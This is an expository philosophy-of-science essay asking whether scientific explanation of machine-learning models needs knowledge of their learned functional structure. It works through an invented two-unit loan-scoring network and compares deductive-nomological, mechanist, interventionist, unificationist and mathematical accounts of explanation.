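# Does scientific explanation of a machine-learning model need deeper access to its workings than explanation for ordinary users?

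## What is being explained, to whom, and what does access to a model's functional structure mean?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule nobody wrote by hand. Its makers choose a learning procedure, which fits the program to examples. The resulting model may detect skin cancer in photographs, predict the shape of a protein or score credit applications. Many of the most successful models are deep neural networks, and the people who build them often cannot say how they arrive at a particular output. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to explain this. Philosophers of science work on this too, because they have argued for decades about what an explanation is.

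Both researchers and ordinary users ask for explanations of machine-learning models. Researchers study the models or use them to study something else. Ordinary users, such as patients, borrowers and job applicants, use a system or are subject to its decisions without specialist knowledge of how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for these non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and holds that explanations for theorists call for something like the scientific method, with experiments, competing hypotheses and theories that improve over time. On one view, the two kinds also differ in depth, because a scientific explanation has to describe how the model's learned parts work together and a user's explanation does not. Critics reply that scientists often manage without such a description, or that users' explanations depend on one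 more than they seem to.

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are not much help here because writers define them differently. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed a small sample of 15 people from industry and academia. Ten of them used "explainability" for accounts of a model's output whatever its inner workings, and ten used "interpretability" for an understanding of the internals. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model, and uses explainability to cover the model's scientific content. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) treat the two words together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree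 on how to separate them. It is safer to ask what someone wants explained, who wants the explanation, and what anyone has to know about the model to provide it.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple calculating units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number calculated from the sum. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are its parameters. In supervised learning, the dominant form of training, engineers feed the network examples for which they already have the correct answers. A procedure compares the network's outputs with those answers, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The engineers decide beforehand how many layers there are and how the units connect, but not what any given unit will end up doing.

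Take an invented bank whose network has two inputs, an applicant's income x and debt y, both in tens of thousands of euros. After training, it has two hidden units (units that lie between input and output) and computes

score = max(0, x − y) − 2·max(0, y − 2)

The bank approves a loan at a score of 2 or more. The first hidden unit, max(0, x − y), gives the amount by which income exceeds debt, or zero if it does not. The second, max(0, y − 2), gives the amount by which debt exceeds 20,000 euros, or zero if it does not. The score is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 30,000 (x = 4, y = 3), both units give 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the bank refuses the loan.

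A file with this network's parameters would contain 1, −1 and 0 for the first unit, 0, 1 and −2 for the second, and 1 and −2 for the output. Anyone with that list could calculate every applicant's score by hand. But to explain how the network treats debt, they would still have to work out that the two −2s have unrelated roles. The one in the second unit sets a threshold at 20,000 euros, and the one in the output doubles a penalty.

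This example takes a minute to work out, but real networks can have billions of parameters, and the same task becomes a research programme. Beisbart and Räz point out that even when scientists know all the parameters, the interactions between so many units are too complex for them to match the units' activity to features that people recognise in the data. Creel makes the same point about tracing in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Someone with the weights and an input image could trace the response of each of thousands of neurons through to the final classification, and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water.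 It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence in it.

### One output, the general behaviour, the world

The refused applicant wants an explanation of one output, including why it was −1 and why they got no loan. A regulator would more likely ask about the network's general behaviour, such as which applicants it favours. For the loan network's approvals, that question has a complete answer. Up to a debt of 20,000 euros, an applicant needs an income at least 20,000 euros above the debt. Above that, every further 10,000 euros of debt raises the required income by 30,000 euros, so an applicant who owes 30,000 euros needs an income of at least 70,000.

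Answering the applicant's question is not enough to answer the regulator's. Creel warns against treating the transparency of single predictions as transparency of the whole model, since a few paths through a program may be easy to follow while the rest are hopelessly complicated.

The approval rule also doesn't mention hidden units. Someone could state it correctly, perhaps after a lot of testing, without knowing what happens between input and output. So a complete description of what a model does still doesn't describe how it does it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call a method local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the whole model. They reserve "holistic" for an explanation that captures the entire functional structure of a trained model. Their example of a global method that isn't holistic is the partial dependence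 plot, a curve of how the output varies on average with one input. For the loan network, this curve would fall as debt rises, and fall more steeply after 20,000 euros, but it would not show that a separate unit produces the steeper part.

The last object of explanation lies outside the model. The bank trained its network on the records of past borrowers, and an economist might want to know why some people fail to repay. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists several ways of confusing this question about borrowers with a question about the model. With the loan network, it is easy to mistake a cause of the score for a cause of default. A debt above 20,000 euros does cause a lower score, as anyone can confirm by changing the debt and keeping the income fixed. But such a debt may not cause people to default. Illness or the loss of a job may cause both the debt and the default, and the network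 would still predict default just as well.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reports that the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes the two kinds of ignorance as h-opacity, where an observer has no insight into how a model operates, and w-opacity, where the observer has no insight into what the model represents. Greif adds that the two often occur together but need not. An observer may understand a model's predictions without knowing how it works, or have a full account of its workings and still not understand how it relates to the world.

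"Scientific explanation of a model" is ambiguous because scientists differ in what they are trying to understand. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that scientists outside the science of machine learning ultimately want to understand their own subject matter, such as proteins, and that explaining the model is at most a step towards that. For scientists who study neural networks themselves, the model is the subject matter. The two groups of scientists could easily need different amounts of access to the model.

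### What the recipient must grasp and what the explainer must have examined

An explanation usually has an explainer, who produces it and vouches for it, and a recipient. Asking what an explanation "needs" may mean asking what the recipient must grasp for it to be useful, or what the explainer must have examined to be in a position to give it.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the working picture they already have of the matter, and notes that the fit varies with the person's goal and circumstances. In Creel's medical example, a step-by-step trace of a diagnostic network would be useless to doctors, who want to know which symptoms supported the diagnosis, but would help the system's maintainers find certain faults. The loan applicant probably needs to be told only that the debt is above 20,000 euros and that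 this counted against the application more heavily than the surplus of income counted for it. This explanation is correct (2 against 1) and does not mention hidden units.

The bank may know that the sentence is correct because an engineer worked out what the second unit does. Or a clerk may have rerun the application with smaller debts and, without looking inside the model, found that the score rose to 2 when the debt fell to 20,000 euros. With two inputs, this method is quick and fairly safe. With several hundred, the reruns would cover a tiny part of the possible cases, and the bank would have less reason to vouch for what it told the applicant. It is therefore far from obvious that the explainer needs little access to the model when the explanation is for ordinary users.

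Both senses appear in Beisbart and Räz's discussion of the right to an explanation in European data-protection law. They suggest that people subject to an automated decision want the reasons that justify it, and that knowing those reasons does not require a full account of how the system works. Yet whoever gives the reasons has to explain the decision to some extent. Kästner and Crook mention a looser connection, which is that laypeople's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone understands the system deeply. If so, users who understand nothing of a model's workings may still rely on an expert's examination of them.

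The distinction also affects comparisons between researchers and ordinary users. A researcher who analyses a network is often both explainer and recipient, and so has to examine and grasp a great deal. An ordinary user is nearly always just a recipient. Comparing what the researcher examines with what the user grasps makes scientific explanation look far more demanding, but part of the difference comes from comparing two different things. A fair comparison treats examination and grasp separately. It also has to allow for researchers who are only recipients, such as a biologist who reads about a network that another laboratory has analysed.

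### Opacity, and degrees of access

An explanation should remove opacity, and the most frequently cited definition of opacity in this debate is the one Humphreys gave for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys illustrates relevance with a mathematical proof, in which one reader may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem while another finds it too trivial to keep. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so the loan network may have been transparent to the engineer even though it was opaque to the applicant on the day of the refusal.

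Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from a person's limitations. If so, that opacity affects researchers and users equally, whatever their training. The relative definition is still more useful for comparing the two groups, because it allows the same model to be opaque to one and not to the other.

Humphreys's definition leaves open which elements are "epistemically relevant". Boge discusses a narrow reading by the philosopher Juan Durán, on which the relevant elements are those that bear on whether the model's results are justified. Extensive testing might then be enough, without looking inside the model. Boge prefers a wider reading that also counts whatever one needs to *understand* the model. Kästner and Crook count any robust pattern that underlies the system's behaviour and matters to the person's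 goals. So two people can accept Humphreys's definition and still disagree about whether a scientist must know a network's inner parts.

Access to a model means what someone can examine or knows of it, and it comes in degrees. The applicant knows one output. The clerk can query the model as often as necessary. An auditor may have the code and all the parameters, and an engineer may also have worked out what the parts do. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* distinguishes whether one can query the model, whether its makers have released parameters and code, whether they have documented the training, and whether others could repeat it. A company can grant or withhold all of these, but it often can't provide knowledge of what the learned parts do, because nobody in the company has it.

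### Creel's three transparencies and the two meanings of "functional"

Creel argues that science needs transparency. She considers only the opacity that competent people face even when they have access to the system, and sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program as a whole carries out. Programmers can lack this knowledge when they use genetic programming. A computer assembles many candidate programs from short strings, runs them on a task, swaps parts among the fittest, mutates them at random and repeats the process. This produces a program that works, but the programmers may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm.

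*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what the packages should compute, but they discovered coding errors that the rest of the field had missed only when they compared the results.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, which corrupts the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal these errors.

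Creel holds that each of the three can occur without the others. The last may be the most useful to the refused applicant. If a clerk typed a debt of 30,000 euros where the form had 3,000, for example, the refusal was a mistake even though the network worked as it should.

Creel warns that by "functional" she does not mean an analysis of a system by the relations among its parts. Kästner and Crook, who argue that safety requires insight into how trained systems work as a whole, use the word in nearly that sense. For them, a system's functional organisation consists in "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". These components may be single neurons or layers, but they may also be groups of neurons spread over several layers that took on a joint role during training without any engineer planning it. The functional organisation differs from the architecture that engineers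 fix in advance, and knowing the architecture does not reveal it.

The difference affects which methods count as successful. LIME, a widely used XAI method, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs for similar inputs. Creel says LIME provides a kind of functional transparency because it shows what mattered to that decision, though she grants that the original system never builds such a linear model. Kästner and Crook list LIME among the methods that do not reveal how internal structure maps inputs to outputs. Both views are correct because they use "functional" in different senses.

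From here on, this report uses *functional structure* and *functional organisation* in Kästner and Crook's sense, to mean the parts a trained model has come to use, what each part does, and how they combine to produce the model's behaviour. In the loan network, Creel's functional transparency would be knowing that the program takes the surplus of income over debt, subtracts twice the debt beyond 20,000 euros and compares the result with 2. An engineer could know this without knowing whether the network uses two units or twenty to calculate it. Knowing the functional structure includes knowing that there are two units, that one measures the surplus and the other the debt beyond 20,000 euros, and that the output subtracts twice the second from the first.

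## What does each account of scientific explanation require us to know about the inside of a model?

The engineer who has worked out what the loan network's two hidden units do knows more about it than the clerk who only reruns applications. Whether a scientific explanation of the refusal needs this extra knowledge depends on what makes an explanation scientific. Philosophers of science have proposed at least seven accounts that one might apply to a network, and these accounts differ in how much of the network's inner workings an explanation must mention.

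Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the distinction to sort explanations in machine learning. Someone may explain an output by the model's parameters, for instance, or the model's general behaviour by the way engineers trained it. He points out that people who don't want the inner workings explained may still need them in the explanans. To compare the accounts fairly, the explanandum has to stay the same, so take the refusal of the applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 30,000. (Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account, on which context decides what counts as an answer, sets no fixed level of access and so has no place in the comparison.)

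### Deducing the refusal from a law

The modern debate began when Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. This is the deductive-nomological (D-N) account ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little because the glass warms and expands before it does, leaving it more room. It then rises fast because it warms too and expands more than the glass. Laws of thermal expansion, together with facts about this thermometer and this water, entail both movements.

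Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a scientific explanation. The statement of what is to be explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The deduction must need at least one general law, the explanans must be testable by experiment or observation, and every statement in the explanans must be true. They also held that a complete explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had had it before the event.

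Anyone with the bank's parameter file can write such a deduction. The law is the network's arithmetic, which holds for every applicant, and the particular conditions are x = 4 and y = 3:

first hidden unit: max(0, 1·4 − 1·3 + 0) = 1

second hidden unit: max(0, 0·4 + 1·3 − 2) = 1

score: 1·1 − 2·1 = −1

Since −1 is less than 2, the bank refuses the loan. The deduction uses all eight parameters, but someone could write it without knowing what either unit is for. Someone who believed that the two −2s had the same function would still get the right score. The deduction would also have predicted the refusal, but so would running the network.

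The D-N account requires a true general statement from which the output follows, but that statement can describe either the network's inside or only its behaviour. For example, under the network's approval rule, an applicant who owes 30,000 euros needs an income of at least 70,000. This applicant owes 30,000 and earns 40,000, so the refusal follows. The explanans doesn't mention hidden units, and giving it doesn't require knowing the network's parameters.

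Some XAI researchers produce explanations close to this form. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe the "abductive" explanation, a minimal set of conditions that is sufficient for the model's answer. For the refused applicant, the set must contain both inputs. An income of 40,000 euros does not guarantee refusal, because the bank would approve the loan if the debt were 20,000. A debt of 30,000 does not guarantee it either, because a high enough income would outweigh it. For someone with an income of 10,000 euros, the income is sufficient by itself, because the surplus can never exceed 10,000 and so the bank refuses whatever the debt. Proving this for every possible debt requires the formula, since the clerk could try a hundred debts and still leave others untested.

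### Explaining without understanding

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that D-N explanation works for large networks too. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why the network put an image in a given category, they say, one lists all its weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode the image, and deduces the output. They claim that the D-N account and three others (the inductive-statistical, the causal-mechanical and the new mechanist) apply to neural networks as they do to any other scientific phenomenon.

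No human could follow such a deduction, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it still explains the output. If an output follows from one law, it also follows from a large set of laws that jointly entail that law, so the longer argument is still a deduction. Their indefeasibility thesis is that added complexity may make an explanation worse, or too hard to follow, but does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Complexity does reduce *understanding*, which depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. They use "interpretation" for turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for example by restricting it to a single patient or by approximating the network with a simpler formula. They illustrate restriction with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The full explanation cites the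 function |x|, but the function x is enough for positive inputs, and neither explanation lists any of the network's weights.

If they are right, anyone who has the bank's parameters and the application already has a scientific explanation of the refusal. Knowing what the two units do would make the explanation easier to understand, but it isn't required for a scientific explanation.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is either trivial or false, and recommends that the field talk about understanding instead of explanation. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. Erasmus and colleagues reject that reading, since they are concerned with explanations that somebody gives. Páez thinks the thesis is false if it means that someone can always give a *true* description of what produced the output.

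He argues in part that nobody can make sense of the connection between an opaque network's input features and its learned parameters. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and after several layers no simple statement relates them to the output. This is a good reason to think a list of weights will not help anyone understand the network. But none of Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions requires anyone to make sense of that connection, and Erasmus and colleagues have already granted the point about understanding.

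Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different parameter settings give equally accurate models and the training data cannot single one out. In the loan network, for example, swapping the two hidden units along with their weights would leave every applicant's score unchanged, so testing from outside could not reveal their order. But even if the training data don't determine the parameters, the training run produced one particular set, and the engineer can open the file and read it. His argument therefore holds only for people without the file, such as the clerk, or outsiders when a company keeps its parameters secret.

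The more difficult objection is that a trained model is not a law. Hempel denied that a statement could be a law if it amounted to a finite list of particular facts, and Páez holds that a trained model is just a list of facts about individual weights. Yet the loan formula gives a score for any income and any debt, including those of people who will never apply. Páez seems to accept this earlier in the same chapter, where he compares a model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of input and output. The remaining problem is that the formula is about one bank's network, while Hempel wanted laws that do not refer to particular things. The formula could be restated as "any network with these parameters gives −1 for the inputs 4 and 3", but this is just arithmetic, and the only testable claim left is that the bank's computer runs such a network.

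It isn't clear that Hempel would have called this formula a law. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are also sceptical, and add that the D-N explanation of a network has little to do with what XAI researchers do. Páez notes that philosophers have no agreed definition of a law of nature, so the question may remain unsettled. The answer doesn't change how much access the explanation requires, because deducing the score takes the same knowledge whether or not the formula is a law.

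Philosophers object more generally that the D-N account accepts deductions that run in the wrong direction. Schuster and Boge mention the standard example of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the sun, but one can equally deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, and the shadow doesn't explain the height. In the bank example, given a score of −1 and a debt of 30,000 euros, the second unit must give 1, so the first must also give 1, so the applicant's income is 40,000 euros. This deduction is valid, but the score isn't why the applicant earns that much. Supporters of the causal accounts take such cases to show that an explanation has to cite causes.

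### Refusal as the likely outcome

Hempel added the inductive-statistical (I-S) account for events that no strict law covers. Its laws state probabilities, so the premises make the event likely instead of certain. Suppose the bank's records show that it refused 96 percent of past applicants who owed 30,000 euros or more. This applicant owed 30,000, so a refusal was very likely. Anyone with a table of past applications and decisions could give this explanation without querying the network.

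Páez objects that citing statistics of this kind merely repeats that a model is reliable. A good cat detector will probably identify a picture of a cat, but this does not explain how it reached its answer. He is right about the cat detector, where the probability is that of a *correct* answer. The bank's 96 percent is different, because it gives the applicant some information about whom the bank refuses, whether or not those refusals are wise. It still explains little, because the network gives the same application the same score every time and the other 4 percent simply had high enough incomes. Someone who knew the approval rule would not need the percentage.

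Erasmus and colleagues propose using the I-S account to explain how often the mammogram system is right, by citing its training procedure and training images. Páez objects that Hempel's account was about individual events, and that nobody has shown how details of a training procedure can serve as statistical laws. Both objections seem fair. Even if someone answered them, the explanation would require access to the system's training procedure and images, but not to the trained model's internal workings.

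### Electrical signals

Wesley Salmon, who proposed the causal-mechanical account in 1984, held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. He defined that structure in physical terms. A causal process transmits its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time. A moving ball is a causal process, unlike its shadow. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two balls collide.

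On Salmon's account, an explanation of the refusal would cite some of the processes and interactions in the bank's hardware that led to it. The clerk's keystrokes set off electrical signals, which combine in the processor with signals encoding the weights, and eventually the screen shows a refusal. A person could know many of these processes and interactions without knowing that the network has a threshold at 20,000 euros. Salmon's account therefore requires access close to what Creel calls run transparency, knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, which may include nothing about functional structure.

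Erasmus and colleagues apply the account differently, treating the operations of the network's layers as causal processes and the signals between its nodes as causal interactions. Páez answers that this is only an analogy, because the "signals" are numbers, and a number does not carry a mark through space. He is right by Salmon's own definition. He thinks appealing to the hardware doesn't help either, since nobody could match the physical events to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of the same algorithm may involve different physical elements of the computer. Of the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues apply, this one fits a network worst.

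### Parts and what they do

Salmon took most of his examples from physics. Biologists more often explain by taking a system apart, and the "new mechanists" built their account on that practice. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as a collection of entities and activities that regularly bring about a phenomenon, from a starting condition to an end condition. To explain how a cell makes a protein, for instance, a biologist has to name the ribosomes, the messenger RNA and the other molecules involved, and say what each does from the binding of the RNA to the release of the finished protein.

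On most versions of this account, someone who knows only how outputs depend on inputs doesn't yet know a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. Similarly, the clerk's reruns show how the decision depends on the inputs, but not how the network reaches it. A mechanistic explanation of the refusal would follow the calculation through the network. One unit measures how far income exceeds debt and passes on 1. The other measures how far debt exceeds 20,000 euros and also passes on 1. The output unit doubles the second value and subtracts it from the first, giving −1. Because −1 is below 2, the application is refused. This explanation describes the network's functional structure, applied to one applicant.

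Erasmus and colleagues make the account less demanding by allowing a choice of level for a mechanistic explanation: the circuits, the nodes and connections, or a coarse description of inputs and outputs. The third option is hard to reconcile with the drug trial example. The second is more plausible, because a list of parameters names entities (the units) and activities (multiplying and adding).

But such a list also includes things that do not matter. Suppose training had left the loan network with a third hidden unit that computes max(0, −x − 1). No applicant has a negative income, so this unit always outputs 0. The parameter file would list it like the other two. A good mechanistic explanation would leave it out, which requires knowing that it never contributes anything. The problem is worse in a large network, because the parts that matter may be groups of neurons spread over several layers,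 as Kästner and Crook hold, and the list does not show where one group ends and another begins.

Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, Craver regards the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecules that open and close them. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Machamer, Darden and Craver themselves say that each discipline stops at a level it treats as basic, and Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to go below the nodes of a network. A mechanist can therefore accept knowing much less than everything about a model, but even lenient mechanists want to know what its parts are and how they work together.

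Páez denies that a neural network contains a mechanism, because Machamer, Darden and Craver identify a mechanism's entities and activities by their physical properties and locations. His objection may apply more to the word "mechanism" than to the explanation itself. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman suggests replacing "activities" with "operations", which a network performs on the inputs and then from layer to layer. He notes that the mechanistic account will differ little from the interventionist one if it also requires showing which operations make a difference to the output.

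### Changing one thing and watching the result

James Woodward's interventionist account (2003) treats explanation as information about what would have happened if things had been different. A factor explains an outcome if the outcome would change under an *intervention* on that factor. Buijsman quotes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention. Informally, an intervention changes the factor, overrides whatever else normally sets it, affects the outcome only through that factor, and is independent of the outcome's other causes.

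When the clerk changes the debt on the form from 30,000 to 20,000 euros and leaves the income at 40,000, the first unit gives 2, the second gives 0, and the bank approves the loan with a score of 2. The change meets Woodward's conditions because the number on the form no longer depends on what the applicant owes, it affects the score only through the debt input, and the income stays the same. So "the bank refused because the debt was 30,000 euros and not 20,000" is an interventionist explanation, and the clerk can give it without seeing any of the model's parameters.

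The account also allows interventions inside the network. If the engineer forces the second unit to pass on 0 and changes nothing else, the score rises from −1 to 1, and the bank still refuses. Forcing only the first unit, to pass on 2, gives a score of 0 and another refusal. Paying off 10,000 euros would get the applicant the loan only because it changes both units at once. The clerk's sentence is true but leaves this out. Reruns can produce the same two scores, since an income of 30,000 euros with a debt of 20,000 gives 1, and an income of 50,000 with a debt of 30,000 gives 0. But only someone who already knows what the units calculate could tell that each of these reruns changes only one unit's value.

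Whether the engineer's explanation is better depends on what someone wants to know. Woodward's account allows that some explanations are deeper than others, but it does not disqualify the clerk's. Erasmus and colleagues set his account aside for allowing this, because they think the search for "deeper or more satisfying" explanations is pragmatic and should not affect whether a phenomenon counts as explainable. Páez finds the choice odd, since a counterfactual account needs no laws or physical mechanisms, and some XAI research already uses one. He seems right, because Woodward's account needs the least adapting of the causal accounts to fit a network.

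### One pattern for many decisions

On the unificationist account, which Michael Friedman proposed and Philip Kitcher developed, we explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. If a hundred applicants asked the bank why it refused them, a clerk could tell each one a smaller debt at which the loan would be approved, but those would be a hundred unrelated answers. A single pattern covers all the loan network's decisions: take the surplus of income over debt, subtract twice the debt beyond 20,000 euros, and compare the result with 2. Filling in 4 for income and 3 for debt gives the refusal, and filling in other numbers gives every other decision the network can make.

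Finding a pattern that holds for all applicants takes much broader knowledge than the clerk's single comparison. That knowledge amounts to what Creel calls functional transparency. It need not include more about the network's internal workings, because the pattern would unify the decisions equally well however many units the network used. Buijsman suggests that an explanation of this kind could group a model's inputs and outputs under one argument schema without showing what would happen if conditions changed.

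A unifying explanation can also cover many networks at once. The information bottleneck theory, for example, is meant to explain why networks with huge numbers of parameters do well on new data when one would expect them to just memorise their training examples. According to the theory, a network in training first stores more and more information about its inputs and then discards what it does not need for prediction. Schuster and Boge cite it as a clear case of XAI research that aims at unification, but add that later work showed it applies only to a limited class of models. To test such a theory, researchers have to measure what happens inside networks during training, but they do not have to find out what any particular unit has learned to do.

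### The network as a mathematical object

Buijsman argues that causal accounts, strictly speaking, misdescribe machine-learning models. Engineers define a model as a mathematical function that they fit to data, and the tools of explainable AI mostly examine how that function behaves. A model is also software, and he agrees with recent philosophical work that treats software as abstract. A program is a specification that many computers can carry out. It cannot be identical with what happens in any one of them, because that computer may carry it out incorrectly. On this view, causal relations exist in the computers that run the model, not in the function itself.

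He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions and finds that changes to a model's inputs, training data or inner parts can still meet them, so explanation remains possible. A model's output depends on its input, and its accuracy can depend on its training data, whether or not one calls the dependence causal. Facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin because the training images showed mostly people with light skin, and more representative data reduced the gap considerably. Someone can explain this difference in accuracy by examining the data, without looking inside the network.

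Buijsman faces the same problem of direction that the flagpole raised for Hempel. Equations work both ways, so if −1 depends mathematically on 4 and 3, why does the score not explain the income? Some philosophers reply that a change in the output does not correspond to one definite change in the input. The applicant could have reached a score of 2 with less debt or with more income. Buijsman thinks this reply fails because, once someone specifies what counts as the smallest change, there can be just one answer, which existing XAI tools can calculate. (If changes of 10,000 euros in income and in debt count as equal, the smallest change for the applicant is to owe 10,000 less.) His own solution uses the order in which a program runs. Any computer that runs the network has to read the inputs before it calculates the score, and the explanation follows that order.

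However, this order comes from causal processes in computers, so the mathematical account still relies on causes. It may be better to distinguish two things that need explaining. One is the fact that the function's value for 4 and 3 is always −1, and Buijsman's argument applies to that fact. The other is the bank's refusal, which happened at a particular time and place and had causes like any other event, so a causal account does not misdescribe it. This distinction matters little for the question of access, because an explanation in terms of counterfactual dependence requires the same knowledge whether or not we call the dependence causal.

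Some mathematical explanations do differ from causal ones in what they require. The philosopher of science Marc Lange has described explanations by *constraint*, which show that an outcome had to occur because mathematics rules out the alternatives. The refusal has an explanation of this kind. The second hidden unit never passes on a negative number, and the output unit subtracts what it receives from that unit, so the score can never be higher than the surplus of income over debt. The applicant's surplus is 1 and the bank requires a score of 2, so the bank would have refused the applicant however small the penalty for excess debt had been, and wherever the threshold lay. This explanation requires us to know how the network's units combine and that one weight is negative, but not that weight's exact value.

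Other explanations by constraint require no access to any model. Buijsman discusses a fairness theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016). If a disease is more common among women than men, then, outside a few special cases, any test that estimates risk must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, its average estimate for healthy people differs between the sexes, or its average estimate for people with the disease does. A regulator may wonder why a bank's network is fair by one measure and unfair by another. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, the theorem may be the whole explanation, and it would apply equally to every other bank's network.

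### What the word "scientific" adds

The accounts lead to very different minimum requirements for explaining the one refusal:

| Account | Least that the explanation has to draw on |
|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A true general rule that yields the output |
| Inductive-statistical | A record of past inputs and outputs |
| Causal-mechanical | Some of the physical events in the computer |
| New mechanist | What the relevant parts do and how they combine |
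| Interventionist | The effect of changing an input |
| Unificationist | A pattern that fits the model's decisions generally |
| Mathematical | A property of the function, or a theorem about all such functions |

Only the new mechanist account requires knowledge of functional structure. So anyone who argues that an explanation must describe how a model's learned parts work together, simply because it is scientific, assumes that the mechanists are right about science in general. Many philosophers would dispute this. The mechanists developed their account for the life sciences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey reports that some philosophers resist it even there, citing biological explanations that rely on the shape of a network or on mathematical models of change over time. Räz notes that decades of work have produced no universally accepted theory of scientific explanation.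 Schuster and Boge conclude that the right type of explanation depends on the purpose. For example, one can explain a rainbow scientifically either by deducing it from the laws of optics or by following sunlight through the raindrops.

Hempel meant to set scientific explanation apart from other kinds. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he remarks that an account of it is not a dictionary entry for the word "explain" and need not cover explaining how to bake a Sachertorte or repair a radio. But the boundary he drew depends on the form of the explanation, not on how far one looks inside a thing. Repairing a radio, one of the cases he sets aside, takes a good deal of looking inside. By the interventionist standard, the clerk's sentence about the smaller debt already counts as an explanation, even if the clerk meant it only for the applicant.

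Scientists must also have good evidence for their explanations, as a defender of deeper access could point out, but the accounts mostly leave evidence aside. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring that the explanans be well confirmed, but decided that it must be *true* instead. Otherwise, they argued, an explanation could be correct at one time and stop being correct when new findings came in. Their condition defines a correct explanation without giving a way to recognise one. The clerk's explanation meets it if the loan would in fact be approved at a debt of 20,000 euros.

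Rerunning the model settles that. But in a network with several hundred inputs, reruns would leave so much doubt about any general rule that an engineer might have to look inside. A bank that wants to tell its customers the truth has the same reason to look inside, so this reason doesn't distinguish scientific explanation from explanation for ordinary users. If researchers need to know a model's functional structure and ordinary users do not, it must be because of what researchers are trying to find out.

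## Why would a researcher need to know how a model's learned parts work together?

Researchers often want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook base the strongest case for deeper access on this aim. They argue that the usual XAI methods explain particular outputs to particular people, and that such explanations do not show how a model will behave in new situations. To predict that, researchers need to know how the model's parts work together. Kästner and Crook think researchers can learn this by studying models the way biologists study organisms.

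### From explained outputs to new situations

Kästner and Crook say that researchers in explainable AI usually follow a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which they develop a range of methods and match them to the situations where people want explanations. Kästner and Crook grant that this often works. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations show people what they would have to change to get a different decision. But even using many such methods together doesn't give a picture of the whole model, because the results remain unconnected.

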